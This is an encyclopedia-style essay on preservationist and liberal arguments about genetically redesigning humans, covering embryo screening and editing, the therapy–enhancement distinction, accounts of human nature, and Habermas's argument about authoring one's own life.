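# Should Human Nature Be Preserved? Species-Ethics Arguments, Their Liberal Critics, and Succession by AI

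## The dispute over redesigning human beings

Moral and political philosophers dispute whether people should deliberately change the biological traits that their children and later generations are born with. The dispute took its present form in the early 2000s, when the sequencing of the human genome made genetic choice seem practical. Preservationists argue that nobody should deliberately alter human nature (a phrase with several meanings) or some part of it. Their liberal critics judge an alteration by its effects on persons' interests, rights and choices, and give the species no moral weight of its own. Writers now apply the same arguments to AI succession, in which artificial minds replace humanity as the main bearers of civilisation, whether or not humans survive.

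### Selecting and editing embryos

Embryo selection means making several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), testing them, and choosing which one to transfer to the womb. Two carriers of cystic fibrosis, for instance, can pick an embryo that will not develop the disease. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that the change passes to later generations. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the embryos of twin girls whose birth he announced in 2018. Enhancement means any intervention meant to improve a trait beyond what preventing or curing disease requires. Giving a child with an ordinary memory an exceptional one would be an enhancement whether the parents used selection, editing or a pill.

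Of the three, selection is the established practice. It dates to the early 1990s, according to *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), an ethics opinion from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), which represents US fertility specialists. The first tests identified an embryo's sex, so that parents could avoid diseases linked to the X chromosome, and checked for single-gene disorders such as Huntington's disease.

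Newer tests screen for conditions influenced by hundreds or thousands of genes. A laboratory computes a polygenic risk score for each embryo, and parents then rank their embryos by score. *PEStimate*, a 2026 paper on predicting the results of such screening, describes the score as a count of the risk variants an embryo carries, weighted by each variant's estimated effect. Companies already sell these tests. Nucleus Genomics, a US startup, says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, eye colour and intelligence, as CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reported in December 2026.

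Polygenic embryo screening offers less benefit than its advertising suggests. ASRM gives the example of type 1 diabetes, where selecting among embryos from parents of European ancestry might cut the risk by 35%. Only about 0.34% of Americans have the disease, so the absolute reduction is 0.12 percentage points, or roughly one case avoided for every 830 children. Families with a strong history of the disease stand to gain more, and Cohn, Barlevy and Lázaro-Muñoz (2026), in *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, quote company-affiliated researchers who cite a 72% relative reduction for them. But couples can choose only among the embryos they have. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a 2026 study of breast cancer scores, compared the embryo that would be picked by score with the one that would be picked by ordinary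 quality grading, and found that the two were typically only 10 to 12 points apart in the score ranking. ASRM advises clinics not to offer polygenic screening for now, and it considers selection for traits such as height and intelligence to be outside reproductive medicine.

Editing could in principle give a child a variant that neither parent carries, so it gets more attention from philosophers, although it is much further from use. He Jiankui had targeted the gene CCR5, hoping to make the twins resistant to HIV. He served three years in jail, and China changed its law, as Foong (2025) recounts in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*. The tool of that period, CRISPR–Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to rejoin the ends, which early human embryos do poorly. When Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University tried the method, embryos lost large sections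 of chromosomes and sometimes whole chromosomes, according to the university's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*.

Base editing, the newer technique, changes a single letter of DNA and nicks only one strand, and embryos repair that kind of damage well, as Egli's collaborators explain in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026). In September 2026 Egli's team reported using it on one-cell embryos, which they followed for six to seven days. They edited one gene linked to cholesterol and heart disease and two involved in making haemoglobin. In some experiments every cell carried the intended change and development looked normal. In others the team found large deletions, though fewer than with CRISPR, and changes at sites they had not targeted. Some embryos were mosaics, with different changes in different cells. Egli concludes that nobody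 can currently do this safely in a clinic. His colleague Stepan Jerabek doubts there is an easy fix, because editing a gene requires damaging DNA first.

Treating a patient who has already been born differs from editing an embryo. In 2025 doctors gave a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder a customised set of base-editing molecules, and The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes the child as cured. The treatment targeted the liver, so the baby's descendants will not inherit the change.

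The law mostly forbids heritable genome editing. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a 2020 survey, found 96 countries with relevant policies. Of these, 75 prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo (five of them with exceptions), and none explicitly permits it. Eleven explicitly allow laboratory research on edited embryos. Britain licenses such research, and in 2026 a University of Cambridge team used base editing there to study the NANOG gene, keeping the embryos for at most six and a half days. Using the same method to spare a child an inherited disease would be illegal there. US regulations also bar editing embryos that could become babies, though some observers expect this to loosen (Michigan Public, 2025).

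Investors are interested nonetheless. Undark (2026) counted three startups that had considered editing embryos to start pregnancies. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026. Its co-founder Cathy Tie now runs another, Origin Genomics, which hopes to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks, as Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*. But the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two allied bodies still call for a ten-year moratorium, as they reaffirmed in *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

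### Therapy and enhancement

Many people who would welcome a genetic edit to prevent Huntington's disease would object to one for intelligence, and much proposed regulation depends on distinguishing therapy from enhancement. The usual approach defines disease as a departure from normal functioning, or how the human body typically works. Therapy prevents or reverses that departure, and anything beyond that is enhancement. By this standard, preventing Tay-Sachs disease is clearly therapy and adding height for a future basketball player is clearly enhancement, but cases in between are harder to classify.

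Vaccination gives a healthy person an immunity that the unaided body did not have, so if therapy means restoring normal function, a vaccine is an enhancement. If prevention counts as therapy, as it does on the definition above, vaccines are ordinary medicine. But therapy then also includes He Jiankui's attempt to make two healthy embryos resistant to HIV, and it would include an edit that lowered cholesterol for life in a child with no special risk of heart disease. Slowing ageing would qualify too, since ageing raises the risk of most serious illness.

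Height raises a different problem for the line between treatment and enhancement. In 1990 the physicians David Allen and Norman Fost described two short boys, each with a predicted adult height of about 160 centimetres. A brain tumour had left one with too little growth hormone, while the other had very short parents. Growth hormone injections might help both. Only the first boy has a disease, yet both will be equally short, and other people will treat them the same way because of it. The line therefore depends on the cause of the shortness, while the boys care about its effects. A defender can answer that the line was only meant to settle what a health service owes its patients. That is a reasonable use for it, but it leaves open what parents may do at their own expense.

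There is no agreed baseline for memory. Recall normally declines with age, so a drug that gave a woman of seventy-five the memory she had at forty would restore her earlier ability but also raise her above what is typical for her age. A student could take the same drug before an exam. In a May 2002 talk on his book *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama cited Ritalin as an existing drug that raises the same problem. He said that no pathogen causes attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Instead, he said, doctors treat one tail of a normal distribution of behaviour, and many of the children who get the drug are in a grey zone near the cut-off.

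Fukuyama still wants regulators to steer biotechnology towards therapy and away from redesign. Hard cases don't make that policy incoherent, since legislators routinely draw lines through continuous quantities. But hard cases do undermine the idea that labelling an intervention therapy or redesign settles whether it is wrong, so anyone who objects to crossing the line has to explain why. Liberal critics mostly do without the line, because they can ask whom any intervention helps or hurts.

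### Liberal eugenics

"Eugenics" is the old name for attempts to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. In the twentieth century, governments largely ran these efforts. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, the US Supreme Court upheld a Virginia statute in 1927, and doctors in Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people under a 1933 law. Liberal eugenics leaves genetic choices about children to parents, with the state neutral about which traits are better. Fenton (2006), in *Liberal Eugenics and Human Nature*, distinguishes the two by whose values guide them. The old programmes served the nation, race or class, whereas under the liberal version the state only helps parents act on their own idea of a good life, within limits set by possible harm to the child. Drawing on Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who defends liberal eugenics, she adds that parents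 need not aim to create a new kind of being.

The US market in polygenic screening is already close to this model, in that private firms sell and parents choose. Other countries have not followed, and *The new frontier in assisted reproduction*, a 2025 comparison, contrasts American market liberalism with Germany's legal caution.

Whether "liberal" eugenics avoids what was wrong with earlier eugenics depends on what the wrong was. If it was coercion, together with the racism and bad science behind it, then voluntary choice by informed parents removes most of it. In *The Future of Human Nature*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003) worries, however, about a eugenics "regulated by supply and demand", in which one generation's purchases bind the next and nobody has to answer for the result. Parents would also be exercising their freedom over another person's genome, which is awkward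 for the liberal side.

### The main works

In a book published in German in 2001 and in English in 2003, Habermas claims that a child whose parents have designed its genome may be unable to regard itself as the sole author of its life, or to meet its parents as an equal. Fukuyama's 2002 book bases human rights on a nature that all people share. He fears that wealthy parents will breed their social advantages into their children until that shared nature can no longer support equal rights. The American political philosopher Michael Sandel objects instead to the drive to mastery behind enhancement, which he argues erodes our appreciation of talents and children as gifts. He made this argument in "The Case Against Perfection", a 2004 magazine essay that he expanded into a book in 2007.

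Among the liberal critics, the British philosopher John Harris argued in *Enhancing Evolution* (2007) that making people healthier, cleverer or longer-lived is good for the same reasons that medicine and education are good, and is often a duty. In 2001 the Australian philosopher Julian Savulescu had introduced the debate's most quoted principle, procreative beneficence, which holds that parents should select, of the children they could have, the one they can expect to have the best life. Cohn and colleagues find that it is still regularly used in arguments for polygenic screening. In a 2009 chapter, Savulescu denied that being human gives anyone moral status on its own. The American philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in papers from 2009 and in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) that appeals to human nature do not help us decide which enhancements to allow, because our nature contains bad things as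 well as good.

### Three complaints

Critics of redesign often raise several objections together. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii 2026), for example, lists false expectations, the treatment of children as objects, and stigma attached to traits. It helps to sort these objections by who or what is supposed to be harmed. Suppose parents have an embryo edited so that their daughter will have an exceptional memory.

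She might suffer herself. The edit could delete something important, or she could grow up under the expectations of parents who paid for a scholar. This is a complaint about harm to the altered person, and evidence about her health and happiness bears on it directly. It applies awkwardly to selection. Had her parents picked a different embryo, a different child would have been born, so a selected child with a life worth living can't easily say that the choice left her worse off. (Derek Parfit, who made this puzzle famous in 1984, called it the non-identity problem.)

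Or the daughter could be healthy and pleased with her memory while her relationships suffer. Habermas argues that her relationship to her parents would be somewhat like that of a product to its producer. Fukuyama worries about relations between the enhanced and unenhanced classes. On a smaller scale, ASRM notes that when parents transfer their best-scoring embryo first, the family may come to see later-born siblings as less healthy. Proving the procedure safe would not address any of these concerns. Free access for everyone would partly address Fukuyama's concern but not Habermas's.

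The remaining objection is that redesign would remove something valuable from the species, even if every person were better off and on good terms with everyone else. George Annas, a lawyer and bioethicist, has called for a treaty to protect the human species and describes the techniques that threaten it as "crimes against humanity". No study of altered children could confirm or refute this objection, because it is a claim about what has value.

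Liberal critics can take the first two complaints seriously and argue about the facts, since both concern what happens to persons. They reject the third in principle. It therefore matters which complaint a preservationist is making, and readers disagree about which one Habermas makes. He says he does not want to make human nature sacred, only to protect the conditions under which people can be free and equal. Fenton replies that Habermas's argument still assumes a fixed human nature with a value of its own, which genetic technology has called into question.

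## What "human nature" means and whether it can set a standard

Fenton's charge that Habermas assumes a fixed human nature is hard to judge until somebody says what human nature is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* traces much of the confusion to Aristotle and his later readers, who bundled several ideas under one word: what people are like apart from anything humans have done on purpose, what makes them develop as they do, the mature form they develop towards, the form they ought to reach, and whatever makes them members of their kind. In the dispute over redesign, four meanings matter most:

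- an essence, or a set of properties that every human has and that nothing else has
- a cluster of typical traits that most humans have because of how the species evolved
- human form, which is an account in Aristotle's tradition of what it is for a human being to develop fully and live well
- the capacities on which moral life depends, such as reasoning and holding one another responsible

These meanings are easy to confuse. Someone can point to a trait that most people have, treat it as the essence of humanity, and conclude that nobody could live well without it. To keep the meanings apart, suppose geneticists could make a safe, heritable edit that removed hostility to strangers. (They can't, and such a trait surely involves a great many genes.) Would the edit change human nature, and would that be a reason against making it?

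### Essences and the biological objection

Gold has an essence if anything does. Every gold atom has 79 protons, no other element's atoms do, and that number explains why gold looks and behaves as it does. Philosophers have looked for something comparable in humans and proposed reason, language, morality, humour and knowledge of death.

In "On Human Nature" (1986), the philosopher of biology David Hull argued that species have no essence, meaning no set of properties that makes an organism a member. Since Darwin, biologists have treated a species as a lineage that splits off from another, changes and eventually ends. An animal is a dog because of its place in such a lineage, whatever its particular properties. Variation among members of a species is normal. Sometimes all members of a species may share a trait that no other organism has, but Hull called such cases "temporary, contingent and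 relatively rare" (quoted in Machery 2008, *A Plea for Human Nature*). If all humans shared such a trait, a mutation could end that in the next generation, and the child who carried the mutation would still be human.

One way to keep the idea of a human essence is to count as human anything that has enough of the properties on some list. Hull replied that taxonomists had already tried to define species by statistical resemblance, and had found that they could divide the same organisms in indefinitely many ways. He also asked why people would have to be essentially the same to have human rights.

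Some philosophers still defend essences. *Recent Work on Human Nature* (Kronfeldner, Roughley and Toepfer 2014) distinguishes them from those who would drop the concept of human nature and those who would revise it. Even a successful defence would not give preservationists all they need, because an essence would settle who is human without showing that humans ought to continue to exist or that a being without the essence would be worse.

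It is also unclear how anyone would find out what the essence contains. Fukuyama calls it Factor X but, as Goldin (2026) complains in *Human Nature and the Transhuman*, does not discuss how we could know what it is. The American bioethicist Leon Kass proposed treating widespread repugnance at a practice as evidence that it violates something, and he put the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees. Goldin objects that many people not long ago felt the same repugnance at interracial marriage. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum suspects that disgust at unfamiliar people draws on brain circuits that evolved to keep us away from rotting food. If she is right, using repugnance to decide whether hostility to strangers is worth keeping would mean relying on something very close to the hostility itself.

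### Typical traits

Edouard Machery accepts Hull's objection to essences but thinks it does not rule out a more modest notion of human nature. He defines human nature as the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. Examples include walking on two legs, the capacity to speak, fear at unexpected noises, and care for children by both parents. These traits do not define who is human, so a person who cannot speak is no less human. Other animals may share some of them, and the set can change over time.

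The reference to evolution excludes some very common traits. Nearly everyone believes that water is wet, but people learn this by touching water, so the belief isn't part of human nature. Shame probably is, because it looks like a modified version of an emotion that the common ancestors of humans and the great apes had. Saying that a trait belongs to human nature therefore implies that upbringing and culture are not its only causes.

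The British philosopher of science Tim Lewens has criticised both halves of this definition. He finds it arbitrary to count only traits that most people share, since this leaves out evolved traits typical of one sex. He also doubts that we can separate what evolution explains from what people learn from one another. For example, imitation looks like a basic human talent, but if the psychologist Cecilia Heyes is right about how people acquire it, Machery's definition excludes it. Machery (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Human Nature*, accepts that consequence. He answers the objection about sex by arguing that if we include traits typical of one sex, we should also include those typical of regional populations and even families, which would make the concept too inclusive to be useful. This is a good reason to limit the concept, but a weaker reason to limit it exactly as he does.

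More important for ethics, Machery himself says that human nature in his sense "is not normative", and that there is nothing wrong with lacking the traits on the list. Lewens goes further and would leave the phrase "human nature" out of debates about enhancement. In *Matteo Mameli's Why Human Nature Matters and Marco J Nathan's The Quest*, Lewens (2024) points out that people can argue directly about changing attention span, empathy or cardiovascular fitness. They can say whose traits they mean and how the change would come about. A health service that edits embryos raises different questions from a broadcaster that makes better children's television, and asking whether to modify "human nature" obscures the difference.

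Marco Nathan, whose book Lewens was reviewing, replies that campaigns for racial and gender equality need some idea of shared humanity. A list of typical traits can't provide one, because most of those traits aren't shared by everyone.

The list may have a more modest use as evidence about the consequences of enhancement. Ramsey (2012), in *How Human Nature Can Inform Human Enhancement*, agrees with Lewens's criticisms of Machery but still thinks that a concept of human nature tied to the human sciences can inform decisions about enhancement. That seems at least partly right, because traits develop together, and knowing how they usually do so helps us guess what else an edit will change. Liberal critics can use this evidence as readily as preservationists can.

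### Buchanan's argument

Allen Buchanan is willing to grant that human nature exists. In *Beyond Humanity?* he describes it as the characteristics that most mature humans have, that education and training cannot easily remove, and that help to explain both widespread behaviour and the differences between humans and other animals. His case that such a nature forbids nothing is set out most compactly by Buchanan (2008), in *Human nature and enhancement*, an article that appeared in print in 2009. It addresses two fears, that altering human nature is bad in itself and that doing so would leave us with no standard for judging what is good. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

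1. Human nature contains bad characteristics as well as good ones.
2. There is no reason to believe that removing some of the bad ones would endanger the good ones so badly as to make the removal impermissible.
3. So there is nothing wrong in itself with altering human nature.
4. We can and do evaluate human nature, for instance when we call part of it bad.
5. To do this we must have a conception of the good that does not come from human nature.
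6. So altering human nature need not destroy our ability to judge what is good.

A preservationist might attack step 2 by arguing that good and bad traits depend on each other in ways nobody understands. This is a serious worry about many particular edits, but it doesn't undermine step 3, because such an edit would be wrong because of its harmful side effects. Buchanan also accepts that our nature limits which goods we can reach. He compares it to a painter's canvas. The size of a canvas restricts what anyone can paint on it, but that restriction alone is no reason to keep or replace the canvas.

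Step 5 is weaker. People correct English sentences by the rules of English, and nobody infers that the rules must come from outside the language. In the same way, someone might condemn human cruelty out of human sympathy. Being able to criticise any one part of our nature does not show that we could judge the whole of it from outside it.

Step 6 of Buchanan's argument requires only that people keep the capacities they use to judge, so it doesn't need an outside standard. Most proposed edits, such as those to lower cholesterol or increase height, would leave these capacities intact. An edit that damaged sympathy or practical reasoning might not, and in that case it would be reasonable to fear losing the standard.

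### Human form

Aristotelians give a more ambitious answer to step 5. They hold that the standard is human flourishing, and that we need a conception of the human to know what flourishing is. Groll and Lott, in *Is there a role for 'human nature' in debates about human enhancement?*, start from Buchanan's own definition, which refers to "mature" human beings, and ask what maturity is. It can't be age, because a stunted organism may live a long time. It also can't be what usually happens, because only a few of the thousands of mayflies born reach adulthood. Birds near Chernobyl have smaller brains than other birds, and if radiation covered the whole planet and every bird had a smaller brain, birds would still be failing to develop fully.

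Groll and Lott conclude that even a statistical account of human nature depends on a non-statistical idea of how things are supposed to go for a creature of that kind. They take this idea from the American philosopher Michael Thompson, who calls it a life form. "Tigers have four legs" describes the species and also sets a standard for its members. It would remain true if a disease had left every living tiger with three legs, and each tiger would then be missing one. Thompson thinks that we must refer to an organism's life form even to say what it is doing, since cell division counts as reproduction in an amoeba and as self-maintenance in a human being.

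The remaining step connects being good *as* a tiger with what is good *for* a tiger. Groll and Lott argue that things benefit a creature by helping it live well as the kind of thing it is. A mountain stream is good for a salmon and very bad for a human infant. If that is right, then whatever belongs to human form is part of what is good for humans, and Buchanan's first step fails when "human nature" means human form. Groll and Lott accept that most people may be biased against outsiders. But calling an attitude a bias implies a fault in the person's judgement, and a defect is not part of human form, however common it is.

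This reply seems too quick, because it depends on what "defect" means. If a defect is a failure of biological function, hostility to strangers may not be one, since it may have protected our ancestors and may still work as natural selection shaped it. Human form would then contain some bad things after all. If a defect is instead something we condemn on reflection, human form is wholly good, but only because we left out whatever we judged to be bad, and Buchanan can ask where that judgement came from. Groll and Lott would answer that nobody can describe a living thing without already using some standard for its kind. That is persuasive about legs and hearts, but much less so about social attitudes, where two people can agree about everything humans do and still disagree about which part is the malfunction.

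The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares other Aristotelian responses to this difficulty. Rosalind Hursthouse points out that zoologists and students of animal behaviour still speak of flourishing and defect, even though evolutionary theory has no place for a fully developed form. Thompson holds that we grasp the human life form before we do any biology. His critics suspect that this grasp is only folk biology, the same habit of mind that leads people to see essences in races. Nussbaum gives up the search for a neutral starting point and says that we use ethical judgement to decide which features belong to human nature. *Biotech Enhancement and Natural Law*, a natural-law article in The New Atlantis, likewise adds a separate account of human wellbeing to its description of persons as animals of our species. These responses avoid the conflict with Darwin, but if we use ethics to decide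 what human nature is, it is unclear how human nature can then guide ethics.

Goldin tries to show that human nature can set a standard. He starts from Nussbaum's list of basic capabilities, such as thought, emotion, affiliation and play, which she bases on what people in different cultures value. He then asks which alterations would take one of these capabilities away. Prosthetic limbs pass this test, and so would a drug that restored emotional balance. A drug that made people immune to every unpleasant emotion would fail. Genetically engineering super-athletes might also fail, if it destroyed sport and with it a form of play.

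Longer life is a harder case because the capabilities approach can support opposite verdicts on it. Nussbaum welcomes longer life, whereas Goldin suspects that ageing and facing death gracefully may themselves be exercises of basic capabilities. Some critics also object that a norm for the whole species disrespects groups such as deaf communities, who claim the right to set standards for their own lives. Goldin also admits that if people change by small steps, their view of which capabilities are basic may change with them, and he has no answer to this problem.

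Human form is a less conservative standard than it sounds. Groll and Lott grant that a tiger able to run at 150 miles an hour might be better off because it would hunt better, and they say the same of improved human eyesight. But they think it makes no sense to say that doing philosophy would be good for tigers, because a tiger changed enough to do philosophy would no longer be a tiger. Radical enhancement therefore can't be justified as good *for us*. This removes one argument for radical change but doesn't show that such change would be wrong, and Groll and Lott allow that human form could change enormously through a long series of small improvements.

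### Capacities for moral life

The remaining meaning of "human nature" leaves out most of the biology. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that humans cannot act without taking a stand on whether their desires give them reasons to act, and that this transforms their whole lives. The British philosopher Roger Scruton emphasised responsibility. He described human life as full of indignation, guilt and gratitude, which make sense only among beings who can call one another to account.

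Neither account requires descent from human parents. Angels or intelligent aliens would qualify if they acted on reasons, and anything that does so is traditionally called a "person". Liberal critics have little reason to object, because they care about persons. The drawback for preservationists is that this meaning protects bodily form, lifespan and the ordinary range of talent only where moral life depends on them. It also doesn't settle whether belonging to the species matters for humans who lack the relevant capacities.

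### Removing hostility to strangers

The edit would not change any human essence. Plenty of people are already friendly to strangers, so hostility to strangers can't be a property that every human has, and an edited child would be as human as her parents. To derive a duty to preserve human nature, an essentialist would need to find a property that survives Hull's objection and explain why there ought to be beings who have it. Even then, the duty would forbid only changes that made the child no longer human, and hardly any edit now under discussion comes close to that.

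The answer is different if "human nature" means the traits typical of humans. Machery mentions bias against outsiders as the sort of trait that may belong to human nature. Editing one child would not change what most humans are like, but editing most of humanity would, so in this sense the edit could change human nature. That doesn't settle whether the edit should be made. An objection to it would also need a reason to protect typical traits, and the best candidate is caution. A trait that has lasted so long may do something useful that nobody has noticed, such as keeping people away from infection. This is a reason to study the edit carefully and begin with a small number of people, but good evidence could outweigh it.

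If human nature means human form, the answer depends on how we describe the trait. Groll and Lott would class a bias as a defect and the edit as a repair, perhaps even as therapy. But a toddler who clings to her father when a stranger comes to the door isn't malfunctioning. Hostility to outsiders may also be bound up with attachment to family and friends, much as the capacity for grief is bound up with love. Groll and Lott hold that there is some reason not to remove a vulnerability when doing so would threaten part of the human good, and the same reasoning would apply here. To turn that reason into a duty, an Aristotelian needs an account of human life detailed enough to separate defects from functions, and wide enough agreement on it to justify imposing it on others. She also needs a reason beyond welfare, because liberal critics already count benefits and harms to the people concerned.

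The edit would probably improve the capacities for moral life, since prejudice distorts reasoning, but this would depend on how the edit worked. If it removed hostility by dulling all anger towards strangers, an edited woman might feel no anger at a stranger who robbed her, and on Scruton's account she would have lost part of what it is to hold him responsible.

This meaning comes closest to supporting a duty to preserve human nature, because people who lost these capacities entirely could no longer recognise any duties. Its defenders still have to say which capacities are essential, how much loss is too much, and whom the loss would wrong if the people who suffered it had never known anything else. The resulting duty would protect moral agents but allow many changes to the human body that preservationists want to prevent.

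## Being the author of one's own life

Moral life seems to require the ability to regard one's life as one's own. Habermas fears that parents who design a child's genome may damage that ability, even if the child is healthy, clever and well loved. Suppose again that parents had their daughter's embryo edited to give her an exceptional memory, this time because they hoped she would become a scholar. At sixteen she learns what they did, and she wants to be a carpenter. A girl who had the same memory by luck could leave it unused without worrying about it. Habermas suspects the edited girl may not be able to, and he thinks her parents had no right to put her in that position.

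### The argument in steps

Habermas never sets the argument out as a list, but it goes roughly like this:

1. To live as a free and responsible person, someone must be able to see herself as the sole author of her life.
2. She can do this only if her life began in something that no other person controlled.
3. Parents who choose a child's genetic traits to suit their own preferences put an intention into her body that she can neither answer nor revise.
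4. So a child who learns of the choice may no longer be able to see herself as the sole author of her life.
5. Nobody may expose a child to that risk without good reason to presume her consent, and only the prevention of extreme evils supplies such a reason.
6. So parents may have an embryo edited to prevent a terrible disease, but not to enhance it.

Being the "sole author" of one's life means answering for it, and doesn't require having caused everything in it. The phrase would otherwise be absurdly strong, since nobody chooses her parents or the century she lives in. Habermas takes the idea from the nineteenth-century Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who described a person looking back over a life she mostly did not choose, judging it, and taking responsibility for how it continues. Kierkegaard called such a person an "editor". The worry about the edited girl is that when she tries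 to answer for what she is, she finds that somebody else has already made some of the decisions.

Critics often accuse Habermas of genetic determinism, the belief that genes fix what a person will be like. He denies relying on it. However little an edit achieves, he says, the girl may see herself differently once she knows about it, and "the change would take place in the mind". But his vocabulary invites the accusation. Morar (2015), in *An Empirically Informed Critique of Habermas’ Argument from Human Nature*, counts about twenty places in the book where Habermas calls a child "programmed", and only one where he defends himself against the charge. Still, the charge doesn't refute step 4, which requires only that she know of the choice.

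Habermas does not treat human nature as sacred, so he does not object in principle to taking human DNA apart and recombining it. If an adult had her own body cells altered, he would regard that as much like cosmetic surgery. He objects when one person irrevocably shapes another's life without any basis for assuming that the other person would agree.

### The grown and the made

Habermas distinguishes the grown, which comes about by nature, from the made, which someone manufactures to a design. He bases the distinction on different ways of working, which he traces to Aristotle. A carpenter imposes a plan on wood that does nothing by itself. Farmers, doctors and traditional animal breeders work with living things that regulate themselves, and they fail if they ignore how those things develop. Genetic engineering combines the two. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Habermas quotes, observed that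 a genetic engineer adds something to an organism that is already active, rather than building one, and the organism then carries the change along in ways she can't control. So the edited girl grew in the womb like anyone else, but she has some of her traits because somebody specified them.

Habermas explains why this might trouble her by borrowing a claim about bodies from the German philosopher Helmuth Plessner. A person *is* a body and also *has* one. A woman running for a bus is her body, in that she runs without thinking about operating her legs. When she looks at an X-ray of her knee, she has a body, which she can inspect from outside as her doctor does. Habermas holds that being a body comes first and that people learn the outside view only as they grow up. He also thinks that people need to feel at home in their bodies to tell what they do from what merely happens to them. He fears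 that the edited girl will start to see her own memory the way her parents and their geneticist did, as an item in a specification.

He then raises a doubt about his own argument. Nobody can spend her life looking at herself from outside, and people may get used to being designed and say "so what?", much as they got used to the theories of Copernicus and Darwin. This passage suggests that he isn't predicting mass alienation. He claims only that some people might be alienated, and he has to show that this possibility is serious enough to justify forbidding enhancement.

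Fenton attacks the distinction itself. She sees a continuum, with no sharp line, between a pregnancy without any technology and a genome spliced together in a laboratory. If everything people do on purpose is artificial, then so are cooking and raising children. And wherever we draw the line, she says, an act isn't wrong just because it is artificial. These points are true, but they mostly don't answer Habermas, who would allow a geneticist to edit an embryo in a dish to prevent a terrible disease. For him the important question is whether the geneticist treats the embryo as a patient who will one day be able to reply, or as material.

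A more serious difficulty is that real parents rarely fit either description. A couple who pay to improve their daughter's memory may want a scholar in the family and also want her to have a good life. Habermas says such parents look only to their own preferences, "as if disposing over an object". That is true of some parents, but he gives no reason to think it is true of all who would choose an enhancement.

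### A beginning that nobody controlled

The political theorist Hannah Arendt used the word "natality" for the fact that every birth brings into the world somebody new, who can begin something nobody expected. She thought that all human action was a beginning in this sense. Habermas uses her idea to explain how birth could support a person's sense of freedom. Upbringing shapes people thoroughly, and if a woman were only its product, he argues, she would have no standpoint from which to judge its effect on her. Her body gives her one, because it existed before anyone began raising her and nobody around her chose it. It lets her separate what she is from what has happened to her. If her parents' preferences also shaped her body, she can no longer separate the two with confidence.

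Habermas accepts God as well as nature as a suitable origin for a person's life. A religious woman who believes that God made her for a purpose can still see herself as free, because God is not one of her fellow human beings. He thinks the danger is control by another person.

Step 2 is the weakest part of the argument, and Habermas seems to know it. He admits that nothing in Arendt's description shows that an edited person must lose the sense of being herself. In his postscript, written after discussing the book with critics in New York and Germany, he says that the link between an uncontrolled beginning and the freedom to shape one's life still needs deeper analysis.

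In *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, Pugh (2015) separates this argument from the more familiar worry about parental expectations and explains where it is vulnerable. Other people influence a child before birth. The mother's diet affects the child's development, and some parents play music to a foetus hoping to benefit it. Nobody thinks these children are less able to author their own lives. Habermas might reply that a diet does not usually express a plan for the child. But the music does, and parents play it to improve on normal development, not to treat or prevent disease.

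Therapy is also a problem for Habermas's argument, because removing a gene for Tay-Sachs disease replaces chance with choice just as adding a gene for memory would. If authorship required an uncontrolled beginning, a child cured as an embryo could not be the author of her life, which Habermas doesn't believe. He could say that a cure imposes nobody's values on her. Pugh answers that health is itself a value, and that people disagree about it, since some deaf parents do not regard deafness as an affliction or its removal as a cure. Pugh suggests that liberal critics look for autonomy later in life, in people's ability to examine the values they grew up with and to keep or reject them. A genetically edited child could do that as well as anyone, as long as the edit left her reasoning intact.

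Habermas does better to give up the requirement of an uncontrolled beginning. He can say instead that another person's plan, built into a child's body, may get in the way of her making her own plans. This more modest claim allows for therapy, but he must then explain why a plan in the genes is worse than a plan that parents pursue in other ways.

### Genes and upbringing

Habermas argues that editing a child's genome differs from the plans parents have always had for their children, because parents who bring up a child have to deal with her as a person. They explain, coax, threaten and set an example, and she can argue back. Even if she is too young to argue at the time, she can work out years later what they were doing and free herself from it, through psychoanalysis if necessary. She can't do this with her genome, which he calls "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact". The girl with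 the edited memory can argue with her parents about the edit, but she will still have it. Habermas agrees that she loses nothing if she welcomes it, but her parents could not have known in advance that she would.

The American philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy asked Habermas why a designer should matter, since an ordinary child doesn't choose her genome either. She gets it from her parents' choice of each other and from chance, and she can neglect a talent for mathematics whether it came from luck or from genetic editing. Habermas replied that a designer, unlike chance, is responsible for the result and can be asked to explain it. An edited girl can ask her parents why they gave her a scholar's memory when athletic ability would have been more use to her.

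He adds that once editing is available, an *unedited* child can also treat her genome as her parents' decision, because they chose to leave it alone. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, follows the philosopher Leon-Philip Schäfer in calling this the argument of mere controllability. This shrewd observation causes problems for Habermas. If declining to edit makes parents partly responsible for the result, they cannot protect their daughter's sense of authorship by declining. Only a general ban could do so, because it would leave them nothing to decide. A ban with an exception for therapy would still let a child with a preventable disease blame her parents for it. Habermas accepts this last consequence, and warns that parents who refuse a permitted treatment on principle may face accusations of neglect and their own child's resentment.

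The comparison with early training is harder for Habermas to answer. His postscript describes parents who drill a gifted child in tennis or music before she is old enough to accept or refuse. As an adult she may want something different and resent the years she lost to useless practice. Habermas grants, for the sake of argument, that such training can be as irreversible as a genetic edit and aim as narrowly at one sort of life. He replies that it would then deserve the same criticism, so it cannot excuse editing.

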